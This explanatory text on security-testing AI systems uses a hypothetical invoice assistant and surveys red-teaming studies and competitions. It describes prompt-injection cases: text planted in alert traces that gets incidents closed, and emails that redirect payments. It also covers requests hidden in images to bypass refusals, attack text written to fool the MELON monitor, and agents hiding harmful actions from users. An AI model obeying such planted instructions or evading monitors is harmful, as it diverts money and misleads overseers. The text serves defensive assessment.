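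Measuring effort is still useful for comparing systems. Tseng and colleagues, for example, ask how much computation it takes to train an adversary that beats a given Go program. Adversarial training helped somewhat by that measure. Wang and colleagues found that after KataGo was trained on the ring positions, retraining the adversary took more computation for each improvement in its win rate.

But the measure can go out of date suddenly. The first ring adversary took over 2,200 days of computing on one high-end graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Once its games were available, a skilled player could win by studying them. The company can estimate how much effort a thief would need to find a working invoice today, but it should expect that effort to fall sharply if somebody publishes one.

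### Systems that are secure but often wrong

A system can also be secure and unreliable. Suppose the company tries two versions of its assistant. The first uses an excellent model and can pay any account. The second uses a poor model, but ordinary software refuses every payment to an account that staff haven't approved. The results might look like this:

| Version | Ordinary invoices handled correctly | Crafted invoices that send money to an unapproved account |
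|---|---|---|
| Excellent model, free to pay any account | 99.95% | 2% |
| Poor model, approved accounts only | 90% | 0% |

The second version makes a mistake on every tenth invoice, which will soon frustrate the clerks. But as long as the software check works and the thief can't change the approved list, he can't get money sent to his account, however many invoices he submits. The system's security depends on a rule that holds whether or not the model reads the invoice correctly.

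That result covers one requirement and one kind of adversary. A supplier already on the approved list could still exploit the poor model by sending invoices whose amounts the model tends to read as larger than they are. The company would need a separate requirement and test for overpayments to approved suppliers.

Efforts to improve security can make a system less reliable. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary image classifier with one trained to resist small malicious changes to images. The second did better against those changes and on many kinds of blur and noise. But on images with a severe change in contrast, which can happen without an attacker, it was right only 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for the ordinary classifier. It also did worse on severe fog, so someone choosing a classifier for a roadside camera by its resistance to attack alone would have picked the one that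 copes less well with bad weather.

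## How is a security assessment carried out?

Suppose that after the theft, the company adds a check to its invoice assistant, using ordinary software that refuses to create a payment to any bank account staff haven't approved. The company then hires an assessor to find out whether the thief could still get paid. Most of the assessor's work would be familiar to anyone who tested computer networks twenty years ago, but some steps are new because an attacker can now influence a system just by sending it text.

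### The conventional procedure

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by NIST as SP 800-115, sets out the conventional procedure. It divides an assessment into three phases. During planning, assessors identify what to assess, which threats matter and which controls are supposed to stop them. During execution, they look for vulnerabilities and, where appropriate, confirm that these are real. After execution, they work out the root causes, recommend mitigations and write a report.

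Assessors test the system, examine its documents and settings, and interview the people who run it. Tests show what the system does, whatever its designers intended. But Scarfone and colleagues point out that testers usually have little time and avoid techniques that might disrupt the system, whereas an attacker can take months and doesn't mind disrupting it. They also consider tests less likely than examinations to reveal weaknesses in policies and configuration, so they recommend using both.

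An external test starts from outside the organisation's defences, usually from the internet. An internal test starts from the position of an employee, or of an intruder who has already got in. Assessors doing both usually start with the external test, because anything they learn inside would give them an advantage that a real outsider lacks.

The organisation must also decide whether to tell its technical staff about the test. Overt testing, with their knowledge, is cheaper and more common. Covert testing, which only senior management knows about, better shows how staff respond on an ordinary day. However, it finds fewer vulnerabilities, because its purpose is to show how much damage an intruder could do, and the testers tend to use the simplest way in.

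### A workflow for AI-enabled systems

Allahbakhsh and colleagues keep the conventional procedure but extend it to cover what an attacker can make a model do. Their workflow has six steps:

1. Define the operational objectives that the system must preserve under attack.
2. Identify the behaviour, shaped by a model, that affects each objective.
3. Find the ways in which the adversary could influence that behaviour.
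4. Decide which behaviour will count as a failure, and how serious each kind would be.
5. Run attack scenarios, repeating them if the system's behaviour varies.
6. Report the evidence that connects the attack to the violated objective.

In one example of this workflow, the system being assessed is an assistant in a security operations centre, where analysts watch for attacks on an organisation's network. The assistant summarises alerts, looks up information about threats and recommends how seriously to take each incident. A person must approve any destructive action, but the assistant can recommend closing a case. The objective is that nobody closes or downgrades a serious incident without enough evidence and an analyst's confirmation.

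The adversary in this example is an outsider with no password and no access to the model or its instructions. But an intrusion leaves traces such as file names, email headers and web addresses, which the assistant reads when it investigates. The adversary can therefore plant text in these traces instructing automated tools to treat the incident as a false alarm.

The tester first runs a known alert without the planted text to confirm that the assistant rates it as serious and recommends escalating it. Then the tester adds the text and runs the alert several more times. The attack succeeds if the assistant rates the incident below the threshold for escalation, recommends closing it, or leaves important evidence out of the summary. Clumsy wording in the summary doesn't count, nor does a false statement that doesn't affect escalation.

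The first run matters because the assistant may make the same mistake without interference. If it already downgrades this alert one time in five, a single downgrade after the tester adds the text is weak evidence that the text caused it.

A conventional test of this assistant could end with no findings, since the attack doesn't compromise any account or server. Under the workflow, the tester checks what reaches the analyst, which is where the harm occurs. The workflow is a useful addition, but Allahbakhsh and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical case and report no trials on a real system. There is no evidence yet that assessors who follow it find more than other assessors.

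### Planning the assessment of the invoice assistant

The company first has to authorise the assessment and set its **scope**. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want the authorisation to cover the behaviour that testers may challenge as well as the machines they may attack, such as whether they may plant instructions in documents or trigger the system's tools. The company allows the assessor to send any email to a copy of the assistant, connected to a dummy bank account, but not to flood the live mailbox. The report must mention this limit, because an attacker wouldn't follow it. If another firm hosts the model, the assessor also needs that firm's permission before attacking its servers.

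A reliability tester needs access to the assistant and a good sample of invoices, but seldom needs permission to break anything.

The assessor then lists the **assets**, the things worth protecting, and writes a security requirement for each. The assets here include the company's money, the suppliers' prices and bank details, and the mailbox that receives bills. The requirement for the money is that it goes only to accounts staff have approved. A reliability requirement for the same system might be that the assistant handles 99.9% of invoices correctly.

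The threat model again describes an outsider who can send any number of emails, but this outsider also knows the name of one supplier. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend recording what the adversary can influence as carefully as conventional testers record network access and passwords. The reliability tester's equivalent is the operational profile, which describes a year's mail rather than someone planning an attack.

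The assessor could **map the attack surface** component by component, or start from the harm and work backwards, as *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of work at Microsoft, recommends. In this case, the harm is a payment to the wrong account. The assessor asks what can set the account number on a payment, and finds that a new invoice, a clerk or a supplier's email correcting an earlier invoice can do so. Anyone can send the company an email that appears to be such a correction.

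Corrections may arrive only a few times a year, so a reliability tester might reasonably leave them out.

### Choosing the tests

Scarfone and colleagues distinguish between assessments that verify a particular control and assessments that look for weaknesses someone could exploit. In the first kind, the specification defines the correct result. For example, the assessor submits an invoice with an unapproved account number and confirms that the software refuses to create the payment. A reliability tester might include the same case in functional tests.

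In the second kind of assessment, the assessor looks for behaviour that nobody specified. Suppose the software checks the account when the assistant creates a payment, but not when the assistant edits one that is waiting to go out. The first test would pass every time, and if no requirement mentions edits, no functional test will cover them. A thief could wait until the company owed a supplier money, then send a "correction" that got the assistant to change the account. An assessor who is trying to get money to the wrong account by any route is more likely to find the gap.

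Several methods can help with this search:

| Method | What the assessor does | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Reads the diagrams, settings and permissions, and talks to the engineers | Missing checks and permissions the assistant doesn't need |
| Code and dependency scanning | Runs tools that search the company's code, and the software libraries it uses, for known kinds of flaw | Outdated libraries and familiar coding errors |
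| Fuzzing | Has a program send thousands of malformed or unexpected files | Crashes and inputs that the software mishandles |
| Penetration testing | Tries to use the flaws, often several together, to reach the bank connection | Whether the flaws lead to real harm |
| Optimised attacks on the model | Calculates which small changes to a scan would make the model misread it | Errors that ordinary inputs hardly ever trigger |
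| Human red teaming | Has people play the thief and change tactics as they learn | New tricks, and attacks that depend on how the company works |
| Automated red teaming | Has programs write and vary hostile emails, then score the results | How often known kinds of attack succeed |

A design review is a sensible place to start because it rarely disturbs the system. A reviewer who read the list of the assistant's permissions could spot the editing problem without sending an email. But a review covers the system as its engineers describe it, and they may not know that a recent update gave the assistant a new power.

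Scanners are quick, but they miss some flaws and report others that don't exist. Scarfone and colleagues note that assessors often run more than one scanner and compare the results. Scanning is most useful for problems like one that Microsoft's testers found in a video-processing AI application. The flaw was in an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video component, and not in the model. An attacker could upload a crafted file to try to reach the service's internal resources.

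Fuzzing might crash the program that turns scanned invoices into text. It is less suited to finding the editing problem. A program can easily detect a crash, but it can't distinguish a payment to a thief from any other payment unless someone has supplied a rule for doing so. Allahbakhsh and colleagues note that existing scanners and fuzzers are designed for software defects. An attack on an agent may need several steps, such as planting a document, getting the agent to retrieve it and then influencing which tool the agent uses. They regard generating such attacks automatically and realistically as an unsolved research problem.

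A penetration test can show that a flaw matters, but it is among the techniques most likely to disrupt the system, which is one reason to test a copy.

Optimised attacks usually require full access to the model and a lot of computation. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend trying simple techniques first, since real attackers are more likely to use them. Optimised attacks are more worthwhile if the threat model includes someone who has the model's parameters, as when the company uses a model that anyone can download.

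The assessor should also consider what the model can do. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the example of instructions hidden in an encoding that a large model can read but a small one can't. Testing the small model with encoded instructions would probably waste time. When they tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, they also found that the larger ones were generally better at following instructions, which may make them easier to manipulate.

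National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) describes testing a model against every possible backdoor trigger as intractable. For a backdoor meant to degrade performance, it recommends monitoring the model in use and testing the monitor. Testers deliberately make the model fail, as if an attacker had triggered a backdoor, and check that the monitor detects the change.

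### Making the attempts

The assessor now tries to get the assistant to change the account on a waiting payment. The first few emails fail, but in one reply the assistant asks for an invoice number. The assessor includes one in the next email, which gets further. Following up a near miss like this is good practice in security testing, but a reliability tester who chose each invoice based on the last result would no longer have a random sample from which to estimate the failure rate.

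Once an attack works, the assessor has to measure how often it succeeds. Suppose the assessor emails 50 genuine-looking corrections with no hidden instruction, and the assistant never changes an account. When the assessor sends 50 similar emails with the instruction, the assistant changes six accounts, a success rate of 12%. With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 5% to 24%.

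The assessor should keep the emails used to develop the attack separate from these trials. Adding the early failures to the total would make the finished attack look weaker than it is. But the report should still say how many there were, since that indicates how much work a thief would have to do.

The assessor also has to record the conditions of each trial. A conventional exploit often works every time on the same version of a program, but an attack on a model may depend on the wording of the prompt, the documents the system retrieved or a setting that controls randomness. Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend recording these details along with the model version, the tools the assistant called and the final state of the system. In the invoice test, the final state matters most because the assistant might reply that it has changed the account when it hasn't.

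A reliability tester relies mainly on the number of failures and cases, but a security tester needs a trace from the adversary's action to the harm. Six wrong accounts alone wouldn't show that the emails were responsible.

### Judging and reporting the finding

Allahbakhsh and colleagues class a finding as **confirmed penetration** if the tester has demonstrated the whole path from the attacker's action to the violated objective, and as **conditional penetration** if the attack works only under particular settings or permissions. The editing attack would be conditional if it worked only while an optional automatic-correction feature was on. The company might then be able to switch the feature off that day and repair it later.

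To judge **severity**, the assessor considers how likely the attack is to succeed and how much harm it would do. A success rate of 12% is serious here because anyone can send an email, the money may be hard to recover and no clerk sees the change. Suppose another hidden instruction alters the assistant's summary of an invoice 90% of the time, but a clerk always compares the summary with the original before acting on it. That attack succeeds much more often but does less harm. The assessor should confirm that clerks actually make this comparison, since a busy clerk may read only what the assistant shows. Allahbakhsh and colleagues warn against assuming that human review works.

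Allahbakhsh and colleagues consider existing vulnerability scoring systems inadequate for attacks like these. They want scores to reflect factors such as how much authority the AI component has, whether people can reverse its actions, and how dependably the attacker can produce the behaviour. There is no agreed way to weigh these factors, so two competent assessors could rate the same finding differently. A reliability tester, by contrast, can often rank faults by multiplying each one's frequency by its average cost.

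The **report** then has to give the company enough information to reproduce the attack and repair the flaw. Allahbakhsh and colleagues reject descriptions such as "the model was fooled" because they leave out the adversary, the route and the consequence. An adequate finding might look like this:

| Element | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | Money goes only to accounts that staff have approved |
| Adversary | An outsider who can send email and knows the name of one supplier |
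| Route | An email leads the assistant to edit a waiting payment, and the software doesn't recheck the account |
| Trials | 50 ordinary corrections, then 50 with a hidden instruction, on a copy of the system |
| Result | No accounts changed in the first set, six in the second |
| Conditions | Model version, prompt, settings, permissions and copies of every email |
| Harm | The thief receives the full amount of a payment owed to a supplier |
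| Recommendation | Check the account after every edit and again just before the money leaves |

A reliability report on the same assistant would give the failure rate, an upper bound on that rate, and the mix of invoices in the sample. It wouldn't normally need to describe anyone's intentions.

Scarfone and colleagues also want assessors to look for root causes, which may lie in how an organisation works. Perhaps the engineers who wrote the account check didn't know that another team had let the assistant edit payments. If so, the company would probably make the same kind of mistake again even after repairing this function.

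After the repair, the assessor carries out a **retest** by running the same attack again, then trying variations and other routes, such as getting the assistant to cancel a payment and create a new one. The assessor should also send some genuine corrections, in case the repair has blocked those too. The old attack needs to be kept for future tests because a later update could let it work again, whereas a reliability tester would draw a fresh sample of ordinary invoices.

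As with reliability tests, a change to the system can make the results out of date, so Allahbakhsh and colleagues recommend repeating the attacks. The company can have a program resend the 50 emails after each update, but someone still has to look for attacks that no earlier assessor found.

### What Microsoft learned from red teaming

Microsoft officially set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and for inputs that fooled older kinds of machine-learning models. By October 2024, the team had tested more than 100 generative AI products in over 80 operations. Some of these products were standalone models, and others were applications that connected a model to other software.

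One operation shows why the team prefers to attack whole systems. The testers wrote their prompts by hand. Prompts in a less widely used language revealed which internal functions an application could run. A planted instruction then made the application write a script that called those functions and copied out private user data. Testing the model alone could not have found this route, because the attack depended on functions in the surrounding application.

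In another operation, the team tested a model that accepts both text and images. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but often complied when testers put the request in an image. Testing only typed requests would have made the model seem much safer than it was.

The team found it could no longer do all of this by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free tool that generates and varies prompts, runs known attack strategies and scores the responses. Repeating an attack automatically also helps the team estimate how often it succeeds. Automated scoring works well for simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech, but it is less dependable in specialised fields like medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask experts. The invoice company would have the same difficulty if it used automated scoring to check whether a change to a purchase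 order was suspicious.

Microsoft's red teaming is broader than a security assessment, because its testers may also imitate ordinary users who mean no harm. In one operation, they posed as someone in distress while talking to a chatbot. In another, they asked an image generator for pictures of people such as secretaries and bosses without specifying anyone's gender, sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when someone works to obtain it. This is a good reason to test for it, but these tests involve no adversary and have more in common with reliability testing.

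Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as optimised attacks, and sometimes better. Their experience makes this credible, but they give no figures comparing the two. The pattern may also be temporary. They explain that jailbreaking most models takes little effort, so attackers have little reason to use more demanding methods. If defences against simple attacks improve, optimised attacks may become worth the extra effort.

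### The lack of an agreed standard for red teaming

If two companies each tell customers that their product has passed red teaming, the customers can't assume that the products went through similar tests. One team may have spent an afternoon trying to make a chatbot swear, while the other spent three months trying to steal data.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), Feffer and Sinha examined recent cases in the AI industry and surveyed the research literature. They found significant questions about what AI red teaming means, what part it should play in regulation and how it relates to the older practice in cybersecurity. They accept that it may be a valuable "big-tent idea" and that companies may use it effectively in private, but they think that presenting it as a remedy for every risk verges on "security theater", or measures that look protective without doing much. They drew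 up a bank of questions to help future teams plan their work.

Since then, researchers have proposed several ways of making the practice more consistent. Bullwinkel and colleagues published the scheme Microsoft uses to describe each operation by the system, the person the testers imitated, the techniques, the weakness and the impact. They hoped other teams would adapt it, but still listed standardisation as an open question a year after the criticism by Feffer and Sinha. Allahbakhsh and colleagues made a more recent attempt with their list of recommended evidence. They warn that without a common standard, one report may treat a single harmful output as a critical vulnerability while another dismisses repeated manipulation as a quality problem.

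A shared specification for red teaming still had to be written in 2026. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts which work would do most for AI security. Writing specifications for top-tier red teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness but was not among the ten priorities the experts considered most important, which suggests that they thought it would be relatively cheap.

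The ranking warrants some caution because three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red teaming and could gain customers if such specifications became common. Irregular's researchers also helped design the interviews and workshop that the ranking is based on. Gekker and colleagues disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check whether commercial interests had influenced the recommendations.

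In the meantime, a customer has to ask for the details of each exercise. For the invoice assistant, the company would want to know who the testers were imitating, how much access and time they had, and whether they were allowed to try to move money or only to make the assistant write something it shouldn't.

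## What does it prove when testers fail to break a system?

Suppose the company repairs its invoice assistant so that an email can no longer change the account on a waiting payment. The assessor sends 300 more crafted emails, and none of them moves any money. One success would have proved that the assistant still had a vulnerability, at least under test conditions. The 300 failures are evidence only about the kind of email the assessor sent, and a thief may think of another kind.

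### What 300 failed attempts rule out

By the rule of three, 300 independent attempts without a success put the success rate for that kind of email below about 1%, at 95% confidence. But a thief can send more than one email. If the rate is 1% and he sends 100, his chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The assistant could therefore pass this test and still be more likely than not to pay a patient thief.

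The company would need about 5,840 failed test attacks to be confident that the attacker's chance of success is no more than 5%. It needs about 58 failed test attacks for each attempt he will make, however many he makes. That comes to 584 if a clerk blocks him after ten emails, and 584,000 if he uses a program to send 10,000.

The bound is also much weaker for any single trick. If the assessor divided the 300 emails equally among ten tricks, the thirty failures for each only put its success rate below about 9.5%. A thief who kept using a trick with a 9.5% success rate would have a 63% chance of succeeding within ten emails.

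The tests put no bound on the success rate of an eleventh trick that the assessor didn't try. For example, the assessor may have written every email in English, when the assistant might obey the same instruction half the time in Portuguese. Another 3,000 failed attacks in English would tighten the bound for English emails but wouldn't reduce the company's exposure to Portuguese ones.

### Defences that looked strong

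Researchers first met this problem with image classifiers. The designers of a defence would show that it stopped known attacks, and other researchers would then get past it with a variation on those attacks. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner did this in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), as did Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020).

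Obfuscated gradients are one reason such defences look stronger than they are. Attackers calculate gradients to work out how to alter a picture so that it fools the model. A defence can spoil these calculations even though pictures that fool the model still exist. The standard attack then fails, but an **adaptive attack**, which is designed with knowledge of the defence, can still succeed.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that people who design defences for language models had largely stopped testing them this way, and that many used a fixed list of old attacks instead. The researchers, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the designers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most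 of the defences.

The researchers chose from four methods to suit each defence:

- In the search attack, one language model wrote hostile text and another scored the result from 1 to 10, with up to 800 queries to the target in each scenario.
- In the reinforcement learning attack, a model learned from its own failures, with 32 sessions of five rounds for each case.
- A gradient attack calculated changes to the text directly, though the researchers used it against only one defence.
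- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes.

Many of the tests used AgentDojo, a public test suite in which an agent does simulated office work while text in its emails or files tries to redirect it. These are some of the results for agents running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median queries to first success |
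|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Spotlighting, which marks the trusted text | 75% | 28% | 99% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | 73% | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| PIGuard, which tries to detect hostile text | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MELON, which compares two runs of the agent | 58% | 0% | 89% | 20 |

The row with no defence shows that the search attack works. If an attack breaks the undefended agent every time and then fails against a defended one, the failure is some evidence that the defence works. Spotlighting did almost nothing to stop the attack. PIGuard made attacks harder, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks.

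A failed attack can make a system look safer than it is. The fixed attack never worked on another model, GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence in place, but the search attack succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

The search attack also succeeded more often when it had information about the defence. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON attributes the action to an instruction in the untrusted text. Against one model, the attack succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works. When the researchers supplied that information, the attack program began writing text that told the agent to ignore the planted instruction if it was only summarising, and the success rate rose to 95%.

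In the 29 scenarios that both the human contestants and the search program attacked, at least one person succeeded in every one, while the program succeeded in 69%. The humans had the advantage of many people working on each scenario, but the best single contestant to attempt all 29 still reached 75%. An assessor whose automated attacks have failed shouldn't assume that a person would also fail.

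These attackers had plenty of computing power, and against the detectors their search program had access to the detector's confidence level. Nasr and colleagues studied whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take, and an ordinary attacker might well give up. But the results show that the near-zero attack success rates in earlier papers came largely from weak attacks. In the researchers' view, an evaluation can at best "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

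### New attacks and repeated attempts

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published a smaller experiment that separated the effects of new attacks and of trying again. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes using AgentDojo to test an agent running on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking.

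The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Testers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's tasks and measured them on other tasks. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in three simulated settings they weren't designed for, so a thief might not need to know much about the company's system.

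For the other half of the experiment, CAISI took five malicious tasks and tried each attack 25 times instead of once. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, 25 attempts would have succeeded practically every time. The attacks still failed in about a fifth of cases, which suggests that the chance was close to zero in some cases and high in others. Repetition helps an attacker most where an attack already works occasionally, but where it almost never works, the attacker needs a different approach.

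The average also combined very different kinds of harm. One task was to send a harmless email to a stranger, while another was to email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send a ransom demand.

### Public competitions

A competition can draw on far more ideas than one team of testers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one that the security company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents running on 22 models in 44 simulated settings. They made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model eventually failed on every kind of behaviour the organisers had set as a target.

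The organisers then chose 4,700 of the better attacks and ran them on 19 models. With one query per behaviour, the attacks made the models break their rules on 20% to 60% of the behaviours. With ten queries, the rate approached 100% for most models. Two of the models had not been in the competition, so nobody had written the attacks to target them.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later competition with 13 newer models and stricter rules. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. They broke every model, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. General ability was a poor guide to these differences.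 Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a hard science test, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini.

Participants failed to break Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. They made about 12,000 attempts against it, or about 324 per scenario if spread evenly. The evidence for a typical unbroken scenario is therefore much like the assessor's 300 failed emails, and puts the success rate of those participants' attempts at under about 1%. Successful attacks also kept growing roughly in line with attempts, against Opus as well as the others, so there was no sign that participants were running out of attacks that worked.

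Dziemian and colleagues took successful attacks on each model and tried them on the others. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on every other model, but none that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A tester who tries only attacks that have beaten weak models will therefore learn little if those attacks fail, so it makes sense to start with attacks that have beaten the strongest models.

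An attack that worked once may also fail when someone repeats it on the same model. For the more robust models, about half or more of the successful attacks worked again. If an attack works half the time, a single failure after the company makes a repair could easily be luck, but there is only a 3% chance of five failures in a row if the repair changed nothing.

Later models may be harder to attack. When the researchers ran their collection of 2,679 successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, 16% worked, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But nobody in the competition had tried to break Gemini 3 Pro, so the 16% comes from a fixed list of attacks, the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues found misleading. Gray Swan plans to repeat the competition regularly with new models. Some developers now also use the competition's test scenarios to check models before release. The *Beam Model Technical Report*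 (2026), about a model from the company Reflection that anyone can download, lists them among its outside evaluations.

### Why attack success rates are hard to compare

Even within one competition, the same model can have several success rates:

| What the researchers counted | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts, as a share of all attempts | 0.5% | 8.5% |
| Scenarios with at least one success | 35% | 100% |
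| Successes among the 2,679 collected attacks | 2.5% | 45% |

Opus does better in every row, so a buyer choosing between these two would pick it whichever row they used. Other rankings depend on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly the weakest by share of attempts, but Qwen3 VL 235B did worse against the collected attacks, at 53%.

The 2025 competition has a similar complication, because its success rate depends on whether you count attempts or sessions. About 3.4% of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded, or 62,000. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an average rate of 12.7% because the organisers divided by user sessions, each of which could include several attempts. Both figures are correct, but comparing one competition's rate per attempt with the other's rate per session would be meaningless.

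Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found the same problem in research on jailbreaks. In one study, a new method succeeded on 89% of harmful requests and an older one on 31%. But the researchers gave the new method 392 responses to each request and counted a success if any of them was harmful, while they gave the older method only one response. A request that gets a harmful response 1% of the time has a 98% chance of getting at least one in 392 tries.

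Chouldechova and colleagues tested how often repetition alone would succeed. They took 160 requests from another study and, without using a jailbreak, sampled 50 responses to each from a model with its randomness set high. At least one response counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in the original study had scored 88% on the same model, so the number of tries may explain much of that jailbreak's apparent effectiveness.

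Studies also differ in what they count as harmful. Those 160 requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps, and answering it hardly means a model has been broken. In its own tests of Beam, Reflection cautiously counts any answer to a harmful request as a failure, even if the model withholds the dangerous details. A laboratory that counted only usable instructions as failures would report a lower failure rate for the same responses.

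Then someone has to judge the results, and researchers often use another model to do it. If α is the true success rate, t is the share of real successes the judge recognises and f is the share of failures it wrongly marks as successes, the reported rate will on average be

t · α + f · (1 − α)

In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks on each of two systems actually succeed half the time. The judge that scores the responses is right about 80% of the responses from each system, but it makes different mistakes on the two, so one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%.

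A judge's errors distort the reported success rate more when successes are rare. Suppose attackers beat a system 0.5% of the time, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the real successes but also flags 3% of the failures. The reported rate will be about 3.4%, nearly seven times the true one. When Reflection checked its judge against the majority view of three human reviewers, the two agreed on 91.5% of 600 responses. That may be accurate enough to distinguish models with very different attack success rates, but not models whose rates differ by one percentage point.

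The result of a test also depends on who is attacking. In one challenge from Nasr and colleagues' contest, 9.3% of submissions beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with no defence, and 23.8% beat it with a detector called PromptGuard in place. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably arose because different people attacked the two versions, or because they used on one what they had learned from the other.

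Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to a single attack, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually know less. But "upper bound" is too strong, since the totals include experiments and clumsy attempts by beginners, and a skilled attacker with one good template could do much better than the average. Dziemian and colleagues also warn against reading the rates as measures of security in real use.

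CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* presents a more optimistic view of using such results to choose between models. That seems reasonable for large differences within one competition, where everyone faced the same scenarios and judges. Comparing rates from different developers' reports would be much less reasonable.

### What proofs and certificates guarantee

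To cover attacks that nobody has tried, cryptographers define security against every attacker who meets stated assumptions, such as a limit on computing power, and then try to prove that a system satisfies the definition. Such a proof guarantees security only if the assumptions hold, but it doesn't depend on testers thinking of every attack.

Image classifiers can have a limited guarantee of this kind, called a **certificate of robustness**. One way to get it is randomised smoothing. The system makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and takes the answer that the classifier gives most often. If the classifier would give that answer on at least a share p of all possible noisy copies, no change to the original picture smaller than

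r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the majority answer. This is the formula that gave the distance to the nearest error for a linear model, with σ again measuring the spread of the noise. Taking a vote over noisy copies turns it into a guaranteed minimum for any classifier.

Suppose σ is 0.1 and the classifier gives the same answer on all of 300 noisy copies. The same arithmetic as for the 300 emails gives, with 95% confidence, a p of at least 99%, which makes r about 0.23. These 300 trials limit what even the cleverest attacker can achieve, because the defender chose the noise and a theorem connects the results in noise to every small change an attacker could make. There is no such theorem connecting the results on 300 English emails to the result on an email in Portuguese.

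But the guarantee is narrow. On a small colour picture made of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, a change of 0.23 can shift every number by about 0.004, roughly one step on a scale of 256 brightness levels. A sticker on a road sign changes far more than that. The system also has to run the classifier hundreds of times for each picture. Adding more noise can widen the guarantee, but it also makes the picture harder to recognise.

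This approach doesn't work well for a large language model that reads email. The certificate covers only small changes to an honest input, but the thief can write any message he likes. Running a large model hundreds of times for every email would also be expensive.

Guarantees about the software around the model are more promising. In "plan-then-execute" designs, such as CaMeL, an agent decides what steps to take before it reads any untrusted text, so the text can't add a step. Nasr and colleagues left these designs out of their automated attacks because the attacks were bound to fail in most scenarios. They also warn that the designs suit a limited set of tasks and make agents noticeably less useful. The assistant could plan ahead if a clerk asked it to pay a particular invoice, but not if the clerk asked it to deal with whatever had arrived in the mailbox. And a fixed plan doesn't by itself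 stop a supplier from inflating the invoice total.

Engineers can also try to prove that a system will never take a specific dangerous action. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked this kind of formal verification ninth among the most important work still to be done in AI security. The paper discloses that one of its authors could benefit, having co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents.

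The company's account check would be a good candidate for proof. Engineers might prove that the payment software never sends money to an account outside the approved list, whatever the model produces. The proof would cover every email in every language, as long as the thief can't change the list or the software. But if the engineers had proved this only for new payments, they would have missed the flaw that let an email edit a pending one.

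## How are vulnerabilities mitigated, and how does that differ from correcting errors?

The company had several ways to stop emails from changing the account on a pending payment. To choose among them, it had to confirm the assessor's finding and decide how serious it was. After the repair, it had to test the assistant again and decide what risk it could accept.

Correcting ordinary errors is simpler because each repair removes its share of the failures. Suppose the assistant makes 100 errors a year: 60 on blurred scans, 30 on handwriting and 10 on foreign currencies. If engineers fix the problem with scans, 40 errors remain, because honest suppliers won't respond to the fix by switching to handwritten invoices.

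A thief may respond to a repair by switching to another trick. Suppose one trick works 12% of the time and another works 10% of the time. With the first, his chance of at least one success in 20 independent tries is 92%. If the company blocks that trick and he switches to the second, his chance is still 88%. The repair helps somewhat, since he has to discover the second trick and may give up first. But a check just before the money leaves would help much more, because both tricks have to get past it.

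### Reproducing and scoring a finding

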